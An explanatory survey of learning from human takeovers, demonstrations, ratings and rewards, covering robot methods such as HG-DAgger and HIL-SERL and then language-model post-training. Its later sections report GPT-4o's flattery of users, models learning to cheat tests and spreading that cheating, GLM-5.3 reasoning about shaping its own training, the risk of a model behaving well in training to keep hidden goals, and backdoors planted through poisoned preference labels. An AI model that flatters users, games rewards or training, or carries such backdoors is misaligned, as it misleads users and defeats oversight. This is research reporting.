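The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert actions, then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning. Kelly and colleagues also tested the methods in a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. The cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, DAgger collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. The researchers caution that they did too little driving for these differences to be statistically reliable.

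HG-DAgger also learns from when drivers take over. Its policy consists of several neural networks, and the system measures doubt by how much they disagree. It logs the doubt at every takeover and averages the last quarter of the entries to get a threshold. In simulation, the finished policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states below the threshold, and 7.5 when it started above it. The timing of the takeovers thus helped identify states where the policy was less safe, but did not change the policy itself.

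### HIL-SERL: takeovers with a reward for success

HG-DAgger can only imitate the person. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use takeovers to help a robot find out for itself what works. Their system, HIL-SERL, trains a separate policy for each task:

1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images, and gives a reward only when the task is complete.
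2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. The operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from.
4. Meanwhile, the system trains the policy by reinforcement learning on two stores of data, one for demonstrations and one for practice. It puts the operator's corrections in both and the robot's own steps only in the second. Each update draws equally from the two stores, so a short correction has more influence than its length would suggest.

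For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained HG-DAgger policies with the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. They tested each policy 100 times without help. The table shows five of the twelve tasks.

| Task | Training (hours) | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time taken, imitation | Time taken, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
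| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Passing an object between arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Average of all twelve | – | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

The robots became faster than the examples their teachers gave because discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one, an incentive that imitation learning lacks.

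The imitation average includes two tasks where takeovers were impractical, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan. The baseline for those two was plain behavioural cloning from 50 or 200 demonstrations. HG-DAgger was the baseline on ten tasks and averaged 54% on them. HIL-SERL also had the success classifier, which HG-DAgger did not, so the comparison shows that the same corrections help much more when the robot can also learn from its own results.

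Luo and colleagues tested how much takeovers contributed on three tasks. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, it flipped the object every time, inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard. Takeovers therefore mattered most for precise assembly, where ten times as many demonstrations did not replace them.

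Luo and colleagues measured the operators' workload as the share of steps under human control, averaged over the last 20 attempts. The operators made long rescues early in training and short corrections later, and the share eventually fell to zero. With HG-DAgger, the share did not fall consistently.

A perfect score in 100 trials does not rule out occasional failures. A policy that fails 3% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one of every 20 such tests. Performance may also depend on the task and the set-up. *ReF-HIL* (2026) reports a score as low as 16.7 for the public HIL-SERL code on five other tasks with another robot arm. Long tasks need extra work. To assemble an IKEA shelf, Luo and colleagues trained three policies and joined them with scripted movements, which worked in ten out of ten trials. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises takeover methods of this kind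 for using reinforcement learning to learn a whole task instead of dividing it into stages.

### RECAP: demonstrations, takeovers and practice in one large model

The robotics company Physical Intelligence builds vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained such a model with a method called RECAP. They first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then on demonstrations of one target task. The robot then attempted the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who could take over. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

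The reward is −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty if the attempt fails. A second network learns to predict the total reward still to come, so in a successful attempt it estimates how many steps remain. The system uses the change in this estimate to judge the robot's actions. For example, if the estimate falls from 300 steps to 200 over 50 steps, the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so its advantage is +50. If the estimate is still 300 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −50.

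The system labels each action in text as positive if its advantage is above a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. The policy learns to predict actions from the camera images, the instruction and this label. When the robot is working, the label is always positive, which prompts the policy to produce the kind of action that led to progress. Failed attempts can therefore stay in the training data without the robot copying them.

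Takeovers are an exception, because RECAP labels the operator's actions positive whatever the network predicts. Even a clumsy takeover therefore enters the training data as good behaviour. In the conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that operators cannot guarantee the best action and that taking over can be disruptive. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π*0.6* (2025), describes corrections as a way to fix obvious mistakes and practice as the way to become fast and consistent.

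The robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. On espresso and the more varied laundry task, training on the robots' own attempts and the operators' corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the more varied laundry task. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without interruption.

The takeovers' contribution is harder to determine. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 attempts without an operator and 360 with takeovers. Output per hour fell after the first round and doubled in the second. Robots folding T-shirts and shorts exceeded 90% success after one round of 300 attempts without takeovers. In another test, a policy that had often folded a shirt with its collar facing down reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 attempts, also without takeovers.

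The 2026 version adds a comparison with a model that learned from demonstrations and corrections but not from the robot's own attempts, and this model did worse than the full method on T-shirts and shorts. None of the main comparisons removes only the takeovers, so they do not show what the operators' effort added for espresso and boxes. The HIL-SERL tests are better evidence that takeovers can be essential, but they used small policies that start with far less knowledge.

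### Turning takeovers into values

Both HIL-SERL and RECAP need somebody to define success. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested a reward that needs no such definition. They gave the agent +1 for every step the person controlled, since those steps show the right behaviour, but the agent learned to misbehave so that the person would keep taking over.

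Peng and colleagues solve this problem by setting values directly. During a takeover, the system records the person's action and the action the agent would have taken. It trains the Q-value of the person's action towards +1 and that of the agent's action towards −1. Because the high value is now attached to the person's action rather than to being rescued, the agent can obtain it by acting as the person did. Q-learning with every reward set to zero then spreads these values to other steps.

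People trained agents in the driving simulator MetaDrive with a keyboard. The agents then drove alone on roads they had not seen:

| Method | Steps under human control | Total steps | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 30,000 | – | 7% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 5% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression, another imitation method | 35,800 | 45,000 | 47% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 14,600 | 40,000 | 86% |
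| TD3, reinforcement learning without a person | – | 1,000,000 | 70% |

Proxy Value Propagation had about 77 crashes during training, compared with about 1,740 for TD3. In a second simulator, CARLA, its lead over HG-DAgger was smaller, with a success rate of 73% compared with HG-DAgger's 47%. The other takeover methods were trained fewer times because people's time was limited, so their exact scores are uncertain.

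Adding the simulator's reward to the method lowered its success rate in MetaDrive from 86% to 76%. Peng and colleagues suspect this hand-designed reward did not match what people wanted. HIL-SERL's simple success signal avoids that problem if the classifier recognises success correctly.

### Turning takeovers into preferences

The direction a robot was heading before the takeover may also contain information. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) separates what can be learned from a correction's timing from what can be learned from its content. It uses 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

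The method assumes that each part of the corrected path is better than the corresponding part of the path the robot had planned. It also uses the timing of the correction, assuming that the robot's behaviour kept getting worse until the person stepped in. Both assumptions produce preference pairs, from which the system learns how much the person values each state. A different timing assumption, that the behaviour first improved and then got worse, was less effective.

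The content of a person's corrections was especially useful for inferring where they wanted the object to go, and the timing for predicting when they would intervene. In the tests used to choose the settings, value models based on timing predicted the time left before a takeover with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for those based on content. Combining content and timing worked well for both tasks, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data. The combination also beat a version of MILE, the earlier method that models how people decide to intervene.

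These tests do not yet show that a robot can learn a task this way. Training also used the true goal of each trial, which a deployed robot would not have, and no robot learned a policy from the resulting values. Every recording ended in a correction, so the forecasting test measured how well the system predicted when people would intervene, but not whether it could recognise cases where no one would.

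A single correction can also fit several explanations. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, give the example of a person who pulls a robot arm away from a laptop. The pull also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. They propose letting the person keep the robot's motion fixed and move the laptop instead. In a test with a cup beside the laptop, one of their models learned from edits to the scene that only the laptop mattered, but none learned this from corrections that moved the arm. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it is not yet known whether other people would find such edits natural.

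### Training a classifier to replace the supervisor

Watching for rare mistakes takes a lot of time. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to limit this time in three Atari games. For 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe, as defined by the experimenters. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. A classifier then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

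The results depended on how easy the catastrophes were to recognise. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. It played both games well without catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the agent had to avoid dying on the first level, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. Some deaths still occurred because the agent found situations that the classifier misclassified. Without oversight, agents had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

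Saunders and colleagues had made the task easier by choosing catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. They estimated that the same approach would take years of human time in other Atari games. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) describes classifiers trained on only 500 to 2,000 supervised steps. Those that used a learned model of the environment were about 20% more accurate than those without one, and missed no dangerous action in three of four tests. However, a test on recorded steps cannot include dangerous situations that the agent has not yet encountered.

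### Late, needless and inconsistent takeovers

Kelly and colleagues consider HG-DAgger unsuitable where people can't quickly recognise and respond to danger. Even a moderate delay affects what a system learns. If the car in the example takes ten steps per second and the driver needs one second to react, ten steps of drifting towards the van look acceptable in the recording because the driver hadn't yet taken over.

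A late takeover does little harm to HG-DAgger, because it discards the steps before the takeover. Proxy Value Propagation keeps those steps. The driver's first action, at step 41, gets a value of 1. With γ at 0.9, the agent's action at step 40 then gets a value of up to 0.9, because it led to step 41. If the driver had taken over ten steps earlier, the system would have marked the drift itself as bad. Peng and colleagues do not correct for reaction time, but their results show that the method can work well without a correction when people pay close attention.

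A needless takeover does harm in other ways. If a nervous driver takes the wheel when the car is doing fine, HG-DAgger gains a few extra demonstrations, but Proxy Value Propagation learns to avoid a good action. RECAP learns to treat the operator's actions as good even if the robot would have done the job faster. HIL-SERL should recover most easily, because it eventually learns from the reward which actions work.

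People can also be inconsistent. If a driver sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy trained to minimise its average error may steer between the two and hit it. Luo and colleagues think inconsistent corrections partly explain HG-DAgger's weaker results, and expect it to fall further behind on harder tasks, where people's corrections are worse.

The agent's behaviour affects the quality of the corrections too. Many reinforcement learners choose actions partly at random, which makes them tiring to supervise. Peng and colleagues tested such a policy in CARLA, and people found it hard to react when the car swerved unexpectedly. People had to control the car for 12,300 steps, and the agent succeeded in only 20% of test drives. With a policy that always chose its preferred action, people controlled the car for 6,600 steps and the agent succeeded in 73%.

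### When nobody is there to take over

A robot's success rate during supervised training includes attempts that a person rescued, so, as Luo and colleagues point out, HG-DAgger's training curves probably overstate how well its policies work. A falling rate of takeovers could mean that the policy has improved, or that the operator has become tired or more tolerant. The policy therefore has to be tested without human help, as HIL-SERL and Proxy Value Propagation were.

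In theory, HIL-SERL does little to make a robot depend on rescue, because it updates its value estimates much like virtual Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt proved does not learn to seek or avoid overrides. But Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long rescues that end in success, especially early on, because these inflate the value estimates and make training unstable.

If the robot jams a memory card against its slot and the operator finishes the insertion, the reward raises the value the network assigns to the operator's actions. The network has little other experience of these states, so it probably overrates the robot's own actions there and the steps that led to the jam. Luo and colleagues found that policies improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

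Saunders and colleagues first had a person block every catastrophe, then removed this protection but kept a large penalty for each one. In Pong, the agent kept causing catastrophes at a low rate because its network gradually forgot how bad they were and had to relearn this by causing another. When the classifier stayed in place to block catastrophes, the same forgetting did no damage.

An unattended robot may therefore need a permanent substitute for its supervisor. Kelly and colleagues suggest using HG-DAgger's doubt threshold to hand control to a more cautious controller whenever the networks disagree as much as they did when people intervened. They left this for future work, and it would miss any mistake on which all the networks agree.

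## Language models trained on examples, ratings and rewards

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. We can treat it as an agent whose state is the text so far, whose action is the next token, and whose policy is the probability it gives to each possible token. Its developers first train it to predict vast amounts of existing text. In a second stage, called post-training, they shape how it behaves, and all four channels have a counterpart there or in later use:

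| Channel | In a language model | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | People or other models write answers, and the model learns to predict them | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Reward | People rank answers, and a reward model trained on the rankings scores new ones | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) |
| Reward | A program checks the result, for instance by running tests on code | Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards |
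| Policy | A teacher model gives its own probability for every token the student writes | On-policy distillation |
| Executed action | A user stops an agent or edits its next step | Override |

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning under another name.

An override does not by itself change the model's parameters. If a user rejects a command that a coding agent was about to run, the rejection becomes part of the text the model reads next and can change the rest of that session, but the next user may have to reject the same command. The override affects training only if the developer collects the record and turns it into data, for example into a preference for the edited step over the original.

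### InstructGPT and its labels

The standard recipe for post-training comes from InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built at OpenAI from the language model GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
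2. For another set of 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and reinforcement learning raised its score from the reward model. A penalty kept it close to the model from the first step.

Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on a test page, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it could use their data for training. Ouyang and colleagues used no data from customers who had built the models into their own products, so any corrections made in those products had no effect on InstructGPT.

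A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons but conveys at most 18.5 bits of information, because many of the comparisons follow from the others. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping the comparisons from each prompt together prevented the overfitting.

InstructGPT's answers beat those of the largest model trained on demonstrations alone about 73% of the time. This result measures what preferences add to demonstrations. It does not show that an hour of ranking answers helps more than an hour of writing demonstrations, because InstructGPT was trained on both. Preferences also gave the demonstration-only model some help, because the researchers used the reward model to choose which version of it to keep.

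The contractors agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. If every pair had a right answer and the contractors' errors were independent, each contractor would have a consistency C of about 0.84. Some of the disagreement was probably a matter of taste, in which case more labels would reveal only the majority's taste. Their instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Without the instructions, an auditor could easily misread the rankings.

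### What laboratories do now

Training still followed the same outline in 2025, with more sources of guidance at each step. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning on ideal answers written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users.

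*PaperGym* (2026) calls rewards based on checks a program can run the dominant approach for mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. Where no simple check exists, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and have another model apply it. A rubric is easier to audit than a single score because a reader can see which criteria earned points, but the model in training can still exploit criteria that the judging model checks badly.

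Developers also train agents on tasks with many steps. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes training in which one system generates attempts and another learns from them, so that neither has to wait for the other. The company trained the later GLM-5.3 on a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Other models now supply much of the guidance. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* reports that data generated at least partly by AI has replaced or expanded much of post-training. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teacher models.

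The number of labels is a poor measure of human effort. For example, a person writes a test for a programming task once, and the test may then score thousands of attempts. If the test doesn't cover a case, it misses mistakes in that case every time, and averaging cannot remove such a consistent error.

### Examples and rewards when the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared training on examples with training on rewards in two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "west" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule for both tasks. Other tests kept the rules and changed the images, from black suits to red or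 from New York to other cities.

Both methods started from the same 11-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from some examples, and used equal amounts of computing.

| Change between training and test | Before | More examples | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards given as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, surroundings given as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
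| Directions, surroundings given as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

For the changed directions, the figures count single correct steps.

Training on reward helped in every row, but with new card values it added only 3 or 4 points. With both the new card values and the changed directions, most of the gap between training on reward and training on further examples arose because the further examples lowered the score. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model kept naming compass points whatever the prompt asked for. These results are compatible with Foster and colleagues' favourable proofs about cloning, which assume that the learner faces the same task as the demonstrator.

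Training with reward may help partly because it gives the model practice at revising its answers. A checking program reported the errors in an answer, and the model could try again. In the text version of the card game, training with ten rounds of checking improved performance under the new rule by 6.0 points, compared with only 0.5 points for training with one round.

Training with rewards also depended on first fine-tuning the model on examples. Without fine-tuning, the base model rambled, the checker could not find an answer to score, and every run failed. Starting from a model with too much fine-tuning also failed, because it kept applying the old rule. Chu and colleagues note that other base models may not need examples first, as DeepSeek found with its R1 model.

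The results may also reflect which examples the model was trained on. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training examples to close the gap. It also cites evidence that small models can reason better after imitating a stronger model than after reinforcement learning.

### How a reward model can help without adding information

Language models trained with a reward model usually do better than those trained directly on people's comparisons of answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains the policy directly by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This should work at least as well as using a reward model, because a reward model learns from the comparisons and cannot contain any information about people's preferences that the comparisons lack. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and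 colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why reward models help.

They first prove that under ideal conditions the two methods lead to the same policy. If reinforcement learning includes a bonus for varied answers, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely as its rival. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer that answer 2.7 / (2.7 + 1), or 73%, of the time. The ratio of the policy's probabilities thus predicts people's choices exactly as the reward model does, so fitting one to the data is equivalent to fitting the other. The proof assumes that policies and reward models can represent the same set of rewards, and that training finds the best fit.

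Swamy and colleagues then tested both routes on summarising posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and training algorithm for each. In the direct route, the model trained on the original comparisons. In the other, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the model trained on the best and worst using DPO. GPT-4o judged the second route's summaries to be better. The second route even improved a model that had already trained on the original comparisons, without new human data.

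They tested several explanations. Adding fresh samples by nearly tripling the number of posts made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that such samples simply make the search for a good policy easier. The advantage also persisted with a narrow dataset, so it doesn't seem to come from reward models being better at using varied data.

They favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. In their maze example, a learner judging routes only has to recognise those that reach the goal without crossing a wall, but to follow a good route it has to know the best direction in every cell. A neural network can learn the simpler rule from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that does well by that rule. In line with this, a reward model much smaller than the writing model picked out good summaries about as well as one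 the same size as the writing model.

This gives some support to Griffith and colleagues' reply to their reviewer that judging can be easier than doing. It also implies that the advantage should shrink on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others, and their main experiments cover a single task.

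### A teacher that grades every token

A test that passes or fails an answer conveys at most one bit, however long the answer is. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a method that gives feedback on every token. The student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token in the same place. The student's credit for a token is

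log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the credit is −2.3 when the teacher gives it 0.05 and +0.6 when the teacher gives it 0.9. The discount factor is zero, as in TAMER, so a token's credit doesn't include credit from later tokens.

In one example, the student model treated a question about how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan as an arithmetic problem. The tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning received the largest penalties, while the wrong final answer received almost none because it followed from that reasoning. Storing such scores would let an auditor see where the teacher and student disagreed, but not which of them was right.

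Thinking Machines, an AI company, credits DAgger as an inspiration for its own method and justifies that method with the same argument, that a student must learn to recover from its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this argument applies to language models, which can't delete a token they have written. It applies better to models that can write "that was wrong" and start again.

Distillation takes much less computing than reinforcement learning. Qwen3's developers used 17,920 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning to raise a small model's score from 55.0% to 67.6% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Distillation from a larger model took 1,800 hours and reached 74.4%. The two runs used different sources of guidance, so Thinking Machines ran a closer comparison. It trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model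 to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computing.

That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which in this case took the whole reinforcement learning run. Thinking Machines suggests that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into searching for a good strategy, and that distillation passes on a strategy that has already been found. Distillation therefore takes little compute when a good teacher already exists, but it does not replace the search.

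Distillation can also restore behaviour that other training has damaged. After the company trained a model on its internal documents, mixed with some ordinary chat, the model's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the earlier version raised the score to 83% without losing the new knowledge. Cloning couldn't do this reliably. When the company fine-tuned a model on its own answers, it got worse at following instructions. Each batch of answers differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so the model drifts away from the fixed examples as it learns.

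Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable" because the student can score well only by writing text to which the teacher assigns high probability. This prevents one kind of exploitation, but the student also learns the teacher's faults, including any tendency to exploit rewards.

### Pushing a reward model too far

A reward model, by contrast, gives its highest scores to whatever it overrates most. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimized for those scores. They used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept 10,000 pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy models on the rest. They then trained policies on the proxies' scores and checked the results with the gold model.

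At first both scores rose. Later the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score fell. To describe this, Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from where it started, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as their answers differ. With d as its square root, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d).

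When they instead generated n answers and picked the one with the highest proxy score, it followed

R(d) = d (α − βd).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the second formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the first, it returns to its starting level at 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers found the second formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

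Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty like InstructGPT's kept the policy from moving as far, much like ending training early, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The proxies in these experiments never received new labels, so the curves apply to a project that stops collecting feedback but keeps training. In the Atari games, new judgements had exposed and closed the loopholes in the reward models.

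Dropping the reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the first formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length, a feature that models easily exploit, did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier research mostly took the proxy as given and did not examine how far a policy can safely move on a given set of preference data, which a developer would need to know to decide when to stop.

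### User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also thinks user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

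A small change in how the signals are weighted can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer 0.6 higher. The frank answer scores 0.1 higher overall if ratings make up 30% of the total, but 0.1 lower if they make up 50%. In the second case, reinforcement learning makes flattery more common until the balance changes or training ends.

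The users were not dishonest, so this was exploitation rather than corruption. Each thumbs-up may have accurately shown that a user liked an answer. The mistake was to treat that as evidence of good advice.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they resembled the reward. Before the release, the company gave the model to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, preferences between answers and usage. A model that has learned to please raters will do well on such a test. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead because the users' response was good. It has since said it will block releases over such concerns even when the metrics are good.

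### When one exploit leads to others

Models can learn to cheat from examples, and rewards can then strengthen the cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) describes a task in which a model can pass the tests without solving the underlying mathematical problem, and measures both separately. Models learned to cheat when as few as 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating. The behaviour returned during reinforcement learning, which made it more common and spread it to other kinds of task. Many fine-tuning examples now come from other models, so a developer can introduce cheating without noticing.

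A model that learns to cheat on rewards may also start to misbehave in ways that no reward encouraged. Anthropic published a study of this effect in November 2025, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated it in a simpler, public environment. Across four or five training runs per condition, models that learned to exploit the reward scored worse on separate tests of misaligned behaviour.

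Two remedies worked. One was to fix the environment so that cheating no longer earned reward. The other, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable, so that cheating is not disobedience. With this prompt, the model learns something different from the same reward. Fine-tuning the model beforehand on synthetic documents to implant a belief offered no protection, although tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief.

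These findings make reward flaws more serious than the looping agents in earlier experiments would suggest. An agent that circles in a grid wastes time only in that grid, but a language model may apply what it learned from a badly written test to unrelated work. An auditor looking for the cause of such behavior would need both the rewards and the prompts that accompanied them.

### Models that reason about their own training

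A language model can also consider its training when it decides what to do. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found such reasoning in transcripts of standard tests at the safety organisation Apollo Research. GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that its output might become training data. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account. Nobody had asked it to, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models.

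The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training doesn't change its goals, and then pursue those goals afterwards. Rewards would then reinforce its good behaviour without removing the goals that might later lead it to misbehave. Demonstrations and approval of single steps, as in MONA, don't rule this out either.

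The proofs that a Q-learner has no incentive to avoid overrides concern only what the learning rule encourages, so they provide little evidence about a model that already knows how training works and can reason about it in words.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed during reinforcement learning, out of elaborate reasoning about what a test rewards. OpenAI calls this reasoning metagaming and saw it in one of its models by the end of training focused on capabilities. In some scenarios, researchers could no longer easily tell whether the model thought it was in training. The model could also misjudge what a test rewarded, for instance by concluding that a safety test rewarded following every instruction.

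GLM-5.3 reasoned this way only occasionally, in tests of the finished model, and those tests do not show that the model ever influenced its own training. Højmark and Newman therefore want developers to look for such reasoning throughout training and publish what they find.

### What a released model can show

It is rarely possible to tell from a released model's behaviour which channel caused it. OpenAI had tested the changes in the GPT-4o update separately, and each had looked beneficial. The flattery that followed may have come from the combination. Even three changes allow eight versions of a model, and testing the old version, each change alone and all three together leaves out the three versions with two changes. The GPT-4o update contained more than three changes. Withdrawing it removed all of them at once, which stopped the flattery but could not show how much of it the user ratings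 had caused.

Z.ai has not disclosed the data specific to GLM-5.3, so outsiders such as Højmark and Newman can only guess where the model's reasoning about training came from. Comparing two companies' models cannot settle which kind of guidance works better, because the models also differ in size, pre-training and other respects.

The controlled experiments vary one thing at a time, but they use smaller models and simpler tasks. A developer could narrow this gap by measuring what happens inside a full training run. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common, and tested it on several training pipelines. An outside auditor applying it to a commercial model would presumably need records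 from the training run, which companies seldom share.

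## Corrupted guidance and what an audit can find

Anyone who audits a commercial model has to look for flaws without knowing whether there are any. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw themselves. Some do this to measure how much false guidance it takes to change a model's behaviour, and others to test whether investigators can find the flaw.

Most planted flaws are backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, and then does what the attacker wanted. Honest teachers' errors usually lower performance overall, whereas a backdoor hardly changes the results of ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger.

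### False preference labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a false label must corrupt the reward model before it can affect the policy. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an annotator who puts a secret trigger in some prompts and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. They simulated this annotator by altering an existing set of about 42,500 comparisons.

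The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 212 false labels (0.5%), the share of test pairs in which it gave the harmless answer the higher score fell from 73.3% to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the share stayed at about 74%, even with 10% false labels.

The policy was much harder to corrupt. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters responded to the trigger with harmful answers only when about 5% of the labels (more than 2,100) were false. One likely reason is that the annotator doesn't write the answers, so during reinforcement learning the policy has to produce a harmful answer by itself before the reward model can reward it. When all the false labels concerned one topic, 3% was enough, but the effect mostly stayed within that topic.

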